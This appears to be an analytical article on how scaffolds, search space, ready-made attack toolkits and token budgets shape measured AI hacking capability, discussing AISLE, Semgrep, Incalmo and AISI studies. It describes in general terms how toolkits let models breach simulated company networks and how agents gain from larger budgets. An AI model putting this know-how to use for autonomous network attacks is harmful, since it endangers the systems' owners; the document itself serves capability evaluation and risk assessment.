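Within days, Stanislav Fort challenged the idea that these finds required a model like Mythos. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, whose business is an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that a company's lasting advantage lies in "the system, not the model". AISLE benefits from that conclusion, as Anthropic does from its own claims.

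Fort took the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, added an explanation of where the function's data came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it in a single call without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it. Some of the prompts also hinted at what behaviour to consider, which narrowed the hypotheses to test as well as the code to search.

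A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version and published the results as an update. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Three of the six flagged both versions every time, so their answers did not indicate whether the flaw was present.

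At that rate, a scan of 35,000 files would raise more than 23,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be much lower, because many ordinary files contain nothing suspicious, whereas a repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one. But the test gives no estimate of the false alarm rate for ordinary files. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the study, objected early on that the models did not have to search and could not reliably recognise safe code.

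Fort acknowledged most of this, calling the models' performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The test supports the narrower claim that a non-frontier model can recognise a simple flaw once someone has isolated the function containing it.

### AISLE's scanner

AISLE then built a scanner that reads every file, to answer the complaint that it had handed the models the right code. Fort describes its three stages in *System Over Model*. First, a cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file. A second call then looks for flaws, using that briefing and worked examples of common mistakes. The third stage is several rounds of review that try to reject each finding and can search the rest of the codebase.

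Fort first tested the scanner on the file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines long, in its flawed and repaired versions. Across six models with three runs each, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. Three of the models had also taken part in the comparison of flawed and repaired functions:

| Model | Function, single call: flawed version flagged | Function, single call: repaired version flagged | Whole file, scanner: flawed version flagged | Whole file, scanner: repaired version flagged |
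|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B improved the most. It could not tell the two versions apart before, but with the scanner it mostly could, even though it had a whole file to read. Qwen3-32B got worse, missing the flaw twice. With three runs per cell, these differences are only suggestive.

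The false-alarm figures also understate how many false alarms a person reviewing the output would have to read. Fort counted a run on the repaired file as correct if it produced no finding related to the FreeBSD flaw, even if it raised unrelated false alarms in the same file.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. "A number" of them were real, and AISLE reported several to FreeBSD. The maintainer of the affected code confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years.

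This is evidence that a cheap model in a simple scaffold can find unknown bugs without being told where to look. It is weaker evidence that the scanner would have found the flaw that Anthropic showcased. GPT-5.4-nano detected that flaw in two of three runs on the file known to contain it, but in a full scan the report would have had to rank among the top 30 to 40 of several hundred to get a closer look. If there were 350 findings and the confidence scores were useless, the chance of that would be about 11%. The scores are presumably better than useless, but Fort did not test how much better. The published benchmark also did not include the OpenBSD flaw.

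Fort also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE's full commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. The published table includes only one OpenSSL flaw, the one the scanner detected most reliably.

Scanning the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and running all the benchmarks cost less than $100 in model charges, excluding the human time spent on review. Fort contrasts the scanner's low price with a figure "in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's find. But Carlini and colleagues reported nearly $20,000 for OpenBSD and gave no price for the FreeBSD search. A fair comparison would use the full cost of each search, including the cost of sorting real findings from false ones.

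### Semgrep's comparison of files and functions

On 17 April 2026, the security company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks*, a test that varied the search space directly. It gave five models either the whole file containing each flaw or only the relevant function, with eight runs in each condition. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, and the post recommends using conventional, rule-based tools to pick out suspicious code before a language model examines it. It calls this result "not unwelcome to Semgrep".

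The table below counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model's main finding was in the right function. For OpenBSD, the model also had to identify at least one of the flaw's three parts. The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
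| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total out of 40 | 2 | 35 | 1 | 32 |

Going from a file to a function raised the totals from 2 to 35 and from 1 to 32. Even the whole-file condition had already removed most of the search, since Semgrep had picked the right file out of thousands. (The text of Semgrep's post gives DeepSeek five misses and three empty responses on the FreeBSD function, but those are its whole-file results.)

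How badly the models did depends on the scoring. Semgrep's main finding is that none of them found the two flaws without very revealing hints. By its strictest standard, no run fully explained the FreeBSD flaw, even when the model was given only the vulnerable function. Four runs identified all three parts of the OpenBSD flaw from the function, but in one of those DeepSeek concluded that the code was safe. When given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming a different problem, so a patient reviewer would have found the flaw in those reports.

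The function-only results have the same weakness as AISLE's first test. Semgrep's published results cover only flawed code, and a prompt to find the vulnerability implies there is one. Some of the 35 and 32 successes may therefore have come from models that would also have flagged the repaired function.

Semgrep said that its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but the test matched only part of that method. Anthropic's agents could run the program, and the scaffold launched about a thousand runs in the OpenBSD search. Eight attempts can easily miss a flaw that a large search would find. A model with a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each run would miss it in all eight about two thirds of the time.

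Both companies tested GPT-5.4 on the same FreeBSD file. Using the model, AISLE's scanner found the flaw in all three runs, while Semgrep's simple prompt produced the right main finding in two of eight. The scoring differed, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the comparison favours Fort's view that the surrounding system matters. AISLE released its scanner a few days before Semgrep's post, so the scanner was not designed in response to these results.

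### When the scaffold does the narrowing

Fort's best reply to the charge of unfairness is that a good scaffold narrows the search on its own. Anthropic's scaffold ranked files and assigned them to separate agents, and AISLE's scanner gives the model context on each file before looking for flaws. If the software does this without human help, the narrowing is part of the treatment, not a confounder.

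This is a good argument against treating it as cheating whenever a model is given an isolated function. It also means that a model's failure on a bare whole-file prompt, as in Semgrep's test, is weak evidence of what the model can do in a well-designed system.

AISLE's first test gave the model the function containing the flaw, which Fort could select because Anthropic had already published the flaw. A scaffold without this knowledge has to pass the model thousands of functions, nearly all of them clean, and deal with every false alarm that results. The test therefore measures only the last step of the process and assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded.

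Anthropic had Mythos Preview search many files, while AISLE ran other models on an isolated function and then in its own scanner. None of the three companies reported running Mythos on the isolated function or running the small models in Anthropic's scaffold. The model, the scaffold and the search space all changed together, so we cannot use the published results to separate their effects.

Automatic narrowing may help some models more than others. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models either a minimal prompt or a detailed security prompt combined with a map of how the program's functions connect. With the combination, the small Gemma-4-31B found 86% more real flaws, weighted by severity, while GPT-5.5 found only 2% more. This is consistent with weaker models needing more help with the search.

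However, the prompt and the map changed together, which Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge. They also ran the detailed prompt without the map, and the average number of security flaws found per run was:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

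Adding the map to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma. GLM did much worse with the map than without it, though this comparison may be confounded as well. The GLM runs cost an average of $70.80 without the map and $24.10 with it, so the agent may have done much less work with the map. In all of these conditions, simple pattern-matching had already selected about 150 candidate files, so even with the minimal prompt the model did not have to search the whole repository.

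### Counting flaws in public records

AISLE later compared its public record with Anthropic's in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where Fort wrote that finding flaws is "more like search than an IQ test." In FreeBSD, each company was credited with three officially catalogued vulnerabilities. In one OpenSSL release, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported. When someone scanned the data-transfer tool curl with Mythos, only one of the five issues it reported as confirmed was a real vulnerability.

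Maintainers confirmed that these flaws are real, so they are much better evidence of AISLE's practical ability than the isolated-function test. But they don't show how the two systems compare under equal conditions. The public record does not show how much of each codebase the companies searched, how many runs or hours of expert work they used, or how many false reports they discarded. It also omits undisclosed flaws, and at the April launch more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched.

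Anthropic's own figures have the same problem. The *Glasswing initial update* reports that partners using Mythos found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month, and that the internet company Cloudflare considered its false-positive rate better than human testers'. The partners were searching their own software, presumably with experts who knew it well, and the totals do not show what the same teams would have found with another model.

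Fort's claim of matching Mythos covers finding flaws but not building attacks. Evidence on building attacks comes from benchmarks that remove the search for every model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives each model a known flaw in a browser component and the patch that fixes it. In the same scaffold, Mythos Preview gained full control of the component for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. With the search space held equal, models still differed greatly in their ability to exploit a known flaw.

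## Action space: ready-made tools against a bare command line

An agent's action space is the set of actions its scaffold offers the model. Some scaffolds give the model a command line, where it can run any program on the machine with any settings. Others offer a short menu of operations, such as scanning a network or copying files off a machine, and ordinary software generates the commands. A command line allows a practically unlimited number of commands, while a menu of five operations on a network of 50 machines leaves the model a few thousand choices at any moment, mostly about which machine to move from and which to move to.

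### Fewer steps at which to fail

Suppose an attack takes 30 commands, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the mistakes are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If a menu of tools reduces the same work to six operations, and the model still chooses correctly 95% of the time, the success rate rises to 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The model has not improved, but software now performs most of the steps, and does so the same way every time.

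The size of the gain depends on how reliable the model already is:

| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 95% | 21% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

The menu adds about 26 points at 80% reliability, just over 50 at 95%, 20 at 99% and 2 at 99.9%. A team that measures the gain with one model therefore can't assume the next model will gain as much.

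This arithmetic ignores that real agents can often recover from a mistake. If the model notices every failed step and can retry it once, reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the 30-step attack succeeds 93% of the time. But agents don't notice every failure. For example, a scan with the wrong settings may report that a machine has no flaws, and the agent then moves on.

Steps also differ in difficulty, so a task with fewer steps is not necessarily easier. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* lists 32 steps for The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview sometimes finished, and only 7 for the industrial range, which the model did not finish.

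### The Incalmo experiments

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Incalmo, a set of ready-made tools, on simulated company networks. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and one member worked at Anthropic. Incalmo offers the model five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. The model can also query a database of what the agent has learned about the network and a component that lists possible routes to a target.

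The first version of the study used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, with known flaws and no active defenders. One imitated the network breached at Equifax in 2017. In the baseline condition, the model wrote its own commands for a machine that had all the necessary hacking tools. Singer and colleagues gave each model five trials per network and counted the best one.

The headline comparison, nine networks out of ten with the toolkit and none without it, mixes two measures. It counts networks where at least one model achieved part of the goal with the toolkit, such as stealing one file, but only networks that a model fully completed from the command line. The toolkit has a large lead on either measure. It leads five networks to none on full completion and nine to one on partial success, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 once stole a single file out of 25 from the command line.

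Even with the toolkit, complete success was unreliable. Only one pairing of model and network succeeded completely in all five trials.

A later revision of the paper expanded the test to 40 networks, 30 of them generated by a program. Singer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 in both conditions and ran five 75-minute trials per network. The agent succeeded on 37 networks with the toolkit and 3 without it. A network counted as a success if the agent obtained at least one target in any trial. If the networks were equally hard, a success rate of about 40% per trial would be enough to produce 37 successes.

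To find out why the command-line agents failed in the first version, Singer and colleagues sorted the agents' commands on two of the networks. Depending on the model and network, 28% to 81% of the commands were irrelevant to any working attack. Another 9% to 32% were relevant but had the wrong settings or syntax. Of the 235 commands that were relevant and correct, 229 only identified machines on the network.

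### What the toolkit supplied besides a menu

The toolkit also supplied knowledge of how to attack each machine. When the model selects a machine to move to, hand-written code checks which known flaws that machine has and runs a matching attack. Limiting an agent to the five tasks also prevents it from guessing passwords, which some command-line agents wasted effort on even though it could not work on the two networks that the researchers analysed. But the same limit would leave the agent stuck on a network where guessing a password was the only way in.

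Incalmo's database is another advantage because it keeps an up-to-date list of machines, flaws and login details. An agent at the command line has to reconstruct the state of the network from a long transcript.

Singer and colleagues tried to separate these parts by removing some of them from the first version:

| What the model could use | Result on the ten networks |
|---|---|
| Command line only | Part of the goal on 1 network |
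| 19 ready-made low-level actions, plus the database and route finder | No part of the goal on any network |
| Five high-level tasks, without access to the database or route finder | 1 to 5 fewer networks than with the full toolkit, depending on the model |
| Full toolkit | At least part of the goal on 9 networks |

The second row is the most informative because its 19 actions came from the same library that the high-level tasks use, including the attacks themselves. Ready-made attacks and a good record of the network were therefore not enough. This supports the view that high-level tasks matter. However, those tasks also automate the choice of which attack fits which flaw and where to look for valuable files. The experiment can't show whether the models benefited from fewer steps or from not having to make those choices.

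The third row understates the value of the database because the code behind the five tasks still queried it after the model no longer could. Singer and colleagues did not test the high-level tasks with the record of the network removed altogether.

In the revised study, a variant that used a model instead of the hand-written code to carry out every task failed in all three tests. Dividing the attack into high-level tasks was therefore not sufficient either. The attack also needed something that could carry out those tasks reliably, such as the hand-written code.

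The step arithmetic explains little of the result on the Equifax network. Singer and colleagues divided the attack into 246 states, such as having access to a particular machine. Four of the models reached more than 99% of these states with the toolkit but only 0.8%, or about two states, without it. The command-line agents got stuck almost at the start, before small errors could accumulate over a long attack.

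### Tools that fit the test

The first version of Incalmo contained five exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. The paper's descriptions of the ten networks also mention five exploitable flaws, not counting stored login details that let an agent move between machines. These are very probably the same flaws that the five exploits target. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that the researchers built some of the tooling "specifically with these research scenarios in mind" and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

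The 30 generated networks only partly address this problem. Their layouts are new, so they test whether the toolkit can handle unfamiliar arrangements of machines. But the program assigned their flaws from a list, and the paper's examples from that list also appear in the original ten networks. Success on the generated networks does not show how the toolkit would perform against other flaws.

A similar question arises about the specialist agents in an earlier study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a planner explores a website and a manager then calls on specialists. The team had to attack 14 real web flaws without being told what they were. Four of the specialists each handled one type of flaw, a fifth used a standard web scanner, and a sixth was a generalist.

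The paper labels nine of the 14 flaws as types that had their own specialist: four cross-site scripting, three SQL injection and two cross-site request forgery. This overlap doesn't prove that Zhu and colleagues designed the specialists around the test set. The three types are among the best-known web flaws, so someone who had never seen the test might have chosen the same ones, and the fourth specialist matched none of the 14 flaws.

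The other preparation is harder to defend. Zhu and colleagues collected five or six documents per agent by searching for material on "the specific vulnerability at hand", which could mean either the type of flaw or the flaw itself. They also customised the prompts for each vulnerability, adding details such as a user account. A real attacker could supply an account but could not tailor anything else to an unknown flaw. *AutoPentest (2025)*, which describes a later multi-agent system, explicitly contrasts this with its own approach, in which users give the agents no information specific to the experiment.

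The specialists made a large difference. With GPT-4, the full team exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, about twice the rate of a single agent. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the specialists with a general hacking agent, the team's rate fell to roughly the single agent's level. This team still succeeded about twice as often per attempt as the single agent, but that was roughly six successes against three in 70 attempts.

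The planner mattered too. When the team used its specialists at random, the rate over five attempts fell to a sixth of the full team's. The specialists were useful only when directed to the right place, and the planner did this without knowing the answer. Some of the gain was therefore a real effect of the scaffold, even if the choice of specialists favoured this test. Separate scores for the nine matched flaws and the other five would help to show how much of the gain was real.

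### Whether fitted tools count as capability

One argument for counting Incalmo's ready-made exploits is that real attackers also fit tools to their targets. A criminal group that knows which software a company runs can write attacks for it in advance, and Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo so that others could add to it. The flaws in their test networks were also real and publicly known, and many organisations are slow to fix such flaws, so the exploits would work against some real machines.

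But an attacker who knows which five flaws a network contains has already done much of the work of attacking it. A tool belongs to the treatment only if its benefit carries over to tasks outside the test. Incalmo's database and route finder probably belong, since they should help on any network, but each exploit helps only where its flaw is present. If every flaw in the test networks has a matching exploit, the score is a reasonable estimate of what a well-prepared attacker could do, but too high for anyone else.

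To measure how far the toolkit's benefit carries over to flaws it wasn't built for, one team could finish the toolkit before another team chose the flaws in the test networks. The command-line agent would attack the same networks. Neither the Incalmo study nor the study of specialist teams did this.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit

Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (January 2026) reported that a newer model could succeed against some of these networks from the command line. Without the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data from the Equifax network in two of five trials, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 had failed in all five of its trials. Sonnet 4.5 could make no progress on five of the nine networks tested without the toolkit.

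Two successes against none is weak evidence by itself. If the models were equally good, Sonnet 4.5 would get both successes about 22% of the time. But Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also reports that the model matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure for the networks where any model succeeded, including a type of network on which all its predecessors had failed.

According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised the publicly known flaw and wrote a working attack without looking anything up. The older models had got stuck near this point, and the toolkit had supplied them with knowledge that the newer model already had. The result shows less about flaws outside a model's training data, and Anthropic cautions that this one dates from 2017 and is well documented.

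Singer and colleagues concluded from their first experiments that a good abstraction matters much more than model size. Those experiments used six models from 2024 and compared small models that had the toolkit with large ones that did not. Sonnet 4.5's results show that a better model can replace part of what the toolkit provides. Two OpenAI models have since compromised AISI's Zero Energy network, which is far harder.

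### When the test drops the toolkit

Anthropic changed the scaffold between model generations. The Claude 4 system card has a section on "Cyber-harness network challenges", and The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that Claude Opus 4 was tested with Incalmo. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a command line instead, "given the increase in model capability".

A change like this can hide progress. In the table of step reliabilities, a model that gets 95% of steps right with the menu succeeds 74% of the time, and so does a model that gets 99% right without it. If the first model is older and the second newer, an evaluator comparing these results would see no improvement, even though the newer model makes a fifth as many errors per step. Comparisons within the Sonnet 4.5 system card avoid this problem because they use the command line, but readers can't safely compare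 its results with those from the earlier toolkit tests.

Keeping the toolkit would have caused a different problem, because once most models succeed with it, their scores bunch near the top and the models become hard to tell apart. The command line also better tests what a model can do without help from specialists. Anthropic argues that capabilities that need no special scaffold spread faster and apply more generally.

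The change matters more for Anthropic's conclusion about risk. The system card interprets Sonnet 4.5's failure to obtain any target on five networks as a "critical gap" in its ability to carry out largely autonomous attacks, "significantly reducing the risk of catastrophic harm". But the card describes these as networks from the Incalmo study, where 2024 models with the toolkit obtained at least one target on nine of ten networks. Weaker models with better tools had therefore already obtained at least one target on at least four of the five.

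The failures show a gap in what the model could do from a command line. They are much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the model and a toolkit, whether purpose-built or already available. The toolkit results don't settle that either, because the exploits matched the networks so closely. The two scores are more useful together, with the command-line score as a low estimate and the fitted-toolkit score as a high one.

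Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists both ordinary and "cyber-harness" network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, but reports separate results only for the ordinary ones. Those results include the first "non-assisted" solution by a Claude model. Testing Opus 4.5 on the same networks with and without Incalmo would have shown how much of the toolkit's advantage remained.

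## Token budgets and capability curves

Evaluators cap the tokens, turns, running time or money an agent can use on a task. A cap keeps the test affordable, but it also affects which tasks the agent can solve. The two-by-two example above showed how a difference in caps can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Giving both agents the same cap does not fully solve the problem, because it may stop one agent much earlier in its work than the other.

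### Which tasks a cap cuts off

In July 2026, AISI took 289 hacking and software tasks and compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If one task takes a person ten times as long as another, it therefore takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

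Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task takes a human. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it can fully attempt tasks of up to two and a half hours but can't finish longer ones, however capable the model is. The cap therefore causes failures on the longest tasks, which in hacking tests are often the ones closest to a real attack.

### Equal caps that bind unequally

Some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large software projects, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. With GPT-5.5, the median attempt used 0.40 million tokens in the open-source scaffold Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. A cap of 4 million tokens would have stopped more than half of the Codex attempts and left most of the Terminus 2 attempts unaffected.

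The cap wouldn't necessarily have prevented many of Codex's successes, because many of the longest attempts were failing anyway. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each project by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

How many extra tokens a scaffold uses also depends on the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds tested. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a scaffold's token use with a fixed multiplier.

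The same token cap can constrain one model more than another, even without a scaffold. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) evaluates six models on mathematics problems. With a very high limit, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 4,844 tokens per problem and Qwen-3.6-Plus averaged 18,099. As the limit was lowered, accuracy fell much faster for some models than for others.

Caps on other resources have their own biases. A turn cap favours an agent that packs twenty commands into one script over an agent that runs them one at a time. A time limit favours agents that work in parallel because, as *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out, several agents can use more computation in an hour than one can.

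A shared token cap has the opposite bias, because agents that work together use part of it on instructions and messages. *PACE* (2026) calculates the tokens left for each call by subtracting this overhead from the cap, then dividing by the number of agents times the number of rounds. If four agents share 1 million tokens over five rounds and each has an overhead of 50,000, they have 800,000 left for reasoning, or 40,000 per call. A single agent with the same overhead has 950,000 and can use them all on one line of thought.

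Even two caps of "5 million tokens" may differ. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts output tokens double and cached input tokens, which the model has already processed, at one tenth. An attempt with 4.5 million cached input tokens, 450,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would use up a 5 million cap if every token counted equally, but only a fifth of it under this weighting.

### Capability curves

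A capability curve shows the success rate as a function of the budget. To draw one, evaluators run each attempt with a large cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. For attempt *i*, call this number *κ*ᵢ, and let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the attempt ever succeeded and 0 otherwise. The attempt's score at budget *t* is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all attempts. If three of five attempts succeed, after 1, 6 and 30 million tokens, the curve rises to 20%, 40% and 60% at those points. A test capped at 2 million tokens would have shown a success rate of only 20%.

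This method saves compute because one set of attempts gives a score at every smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, also favours it because each comparison uses the same model and the same completed run. But it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller cap. An agent told it has only 2 million tokens may hurry, skip checks or submit a rough answer at the end. The low end of the curve can therefore understate what the agent would achieve under a real cap of that size.

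If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth from the last doubling:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, so *g* is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth as weak when *g* is below 1. A rise from 60.0% at 25 million tokens to 60.2% at 50 million gives a *g* of about 0.7, which counts as a plateau.

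A plateau shows that more tokens stopped helping a particular model in a particular scaffold, but it doesn't show why. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had both levelled off by 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was apparently stuck at a step it couldn't pass, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

A capability curve may also flatten because the agent quits before using its full budget. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns to build attacks on known browser flaws. Under the benchmark's original rules, the agent quit before its turns ran out in more than 90% of runs, often after declaring further progress impossible. When the scaffold told the agents to continue and summarised their earlier work, the average score rose from 3.07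 to 4.90 out of 16 for DeepSeek's model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for Xiaomi's MiMo. Raising the turn cap under the original rules would have changed the scores almost not at all, and the flat scores would have looked like a plateau in capability.

The benefit of continuing was also limited. DeepSeek's model gained an average of 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying to stop on 42% of its turns.

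Kang and colleagues then built a scaffold that restarts an agent from a summary when it keeps trying to stop, and labels the agent's claims of impossibility as unproven. On the 21 flaws for which Mythos Preview had gained full control of the browser component, MiMo scored 67.0% with this scaffold, 53.3% with ordinary summaries and 32.4% under the original rules. The abstract compares the 67.0% with 58.6% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns and a different scaffold, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

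### The study by AISI and Irregular

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with Irregular on how much small budgets had caused hacking tests to underestimate models' capabilities. Each organisation tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and older models gained less.

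Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings, so another 5 points would require a budget of nearly 100 million tokens.

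AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100 per run. Most of the expense of such a study comes from repeating many tasks many times.

AISI acknowledges that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Its agents used context compaction, without which many attempts would presumably have ended long before 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more within the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters. But AISI did not run the same models at the same budgets in a different kind of scaffold, so the gains it measured reflect the combination of tokens and compaction.

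AISI found a similar pattern on its larger cyber ranges, where performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Gains reached up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether the same holds outside hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Adding AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in each of its five attempts at a task, but an attempt ended if another model judged three consecutive answers equivalent.

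The table compares each benchmark's score at the top of its usual budget range with its score at the larger budget, averaged over models and over runs with and without feedback. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
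|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the cap. This also explains why AISI reported in July that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Published tests of those benchmarks already use budgets near the upper end of that range.

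On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The hacking results are therefore lower bounds on what most of the models can do.

SWE-Bench Pro's flat curve is harder to interpret. In the runs without feedback, 92% ended because the agent kept repeating its answer and only 8% because it ran out of tokens, so the larger cap made no difference to most attempts. A scaffold that pushed the agent to try a new approach might have used the extra tokens better. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they tested only one scaffold.

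### Telling the agent whether it is right

An evaluator can also give one side an advantage by telling the agent during the attempt whether its answer is correct. An agent that has narrowed a problem down to five equally likely answers succeeds 20% of the time with one submission. If it can keep submitting and learns whether each answer is correct, it always succeeds, without understanding the problem any better. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because agents could work through the options.

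The main experiment ran every task with and without feedback. Without feedback, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, its partial score. Answering repeatedly added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

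The scoring helped even the agents without feedback, because it counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. Someone using the agent would have to work out which answer to trust. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

All the hacking runs in the study had feedback on success, so they can't show how much the feedback helped. This is realistic for many attacks, since an attacker can usually see whether a login works or a file has arrived. It is less realistic when the agent is searching for unknown flaws, because nobody tells it which of its suspicions are right. If a new scaffold receives feedback and the baseline must commit to one answer, some of the gap in their scores will come from the feedback, even with equal token budgets.

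### Task horizons at two budgets

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability by its task horizon, the human completion time at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, such as 80%. Because a token cap makes agents fail the longest tasks first, the horizon depends heavily on the budget. In its July results, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

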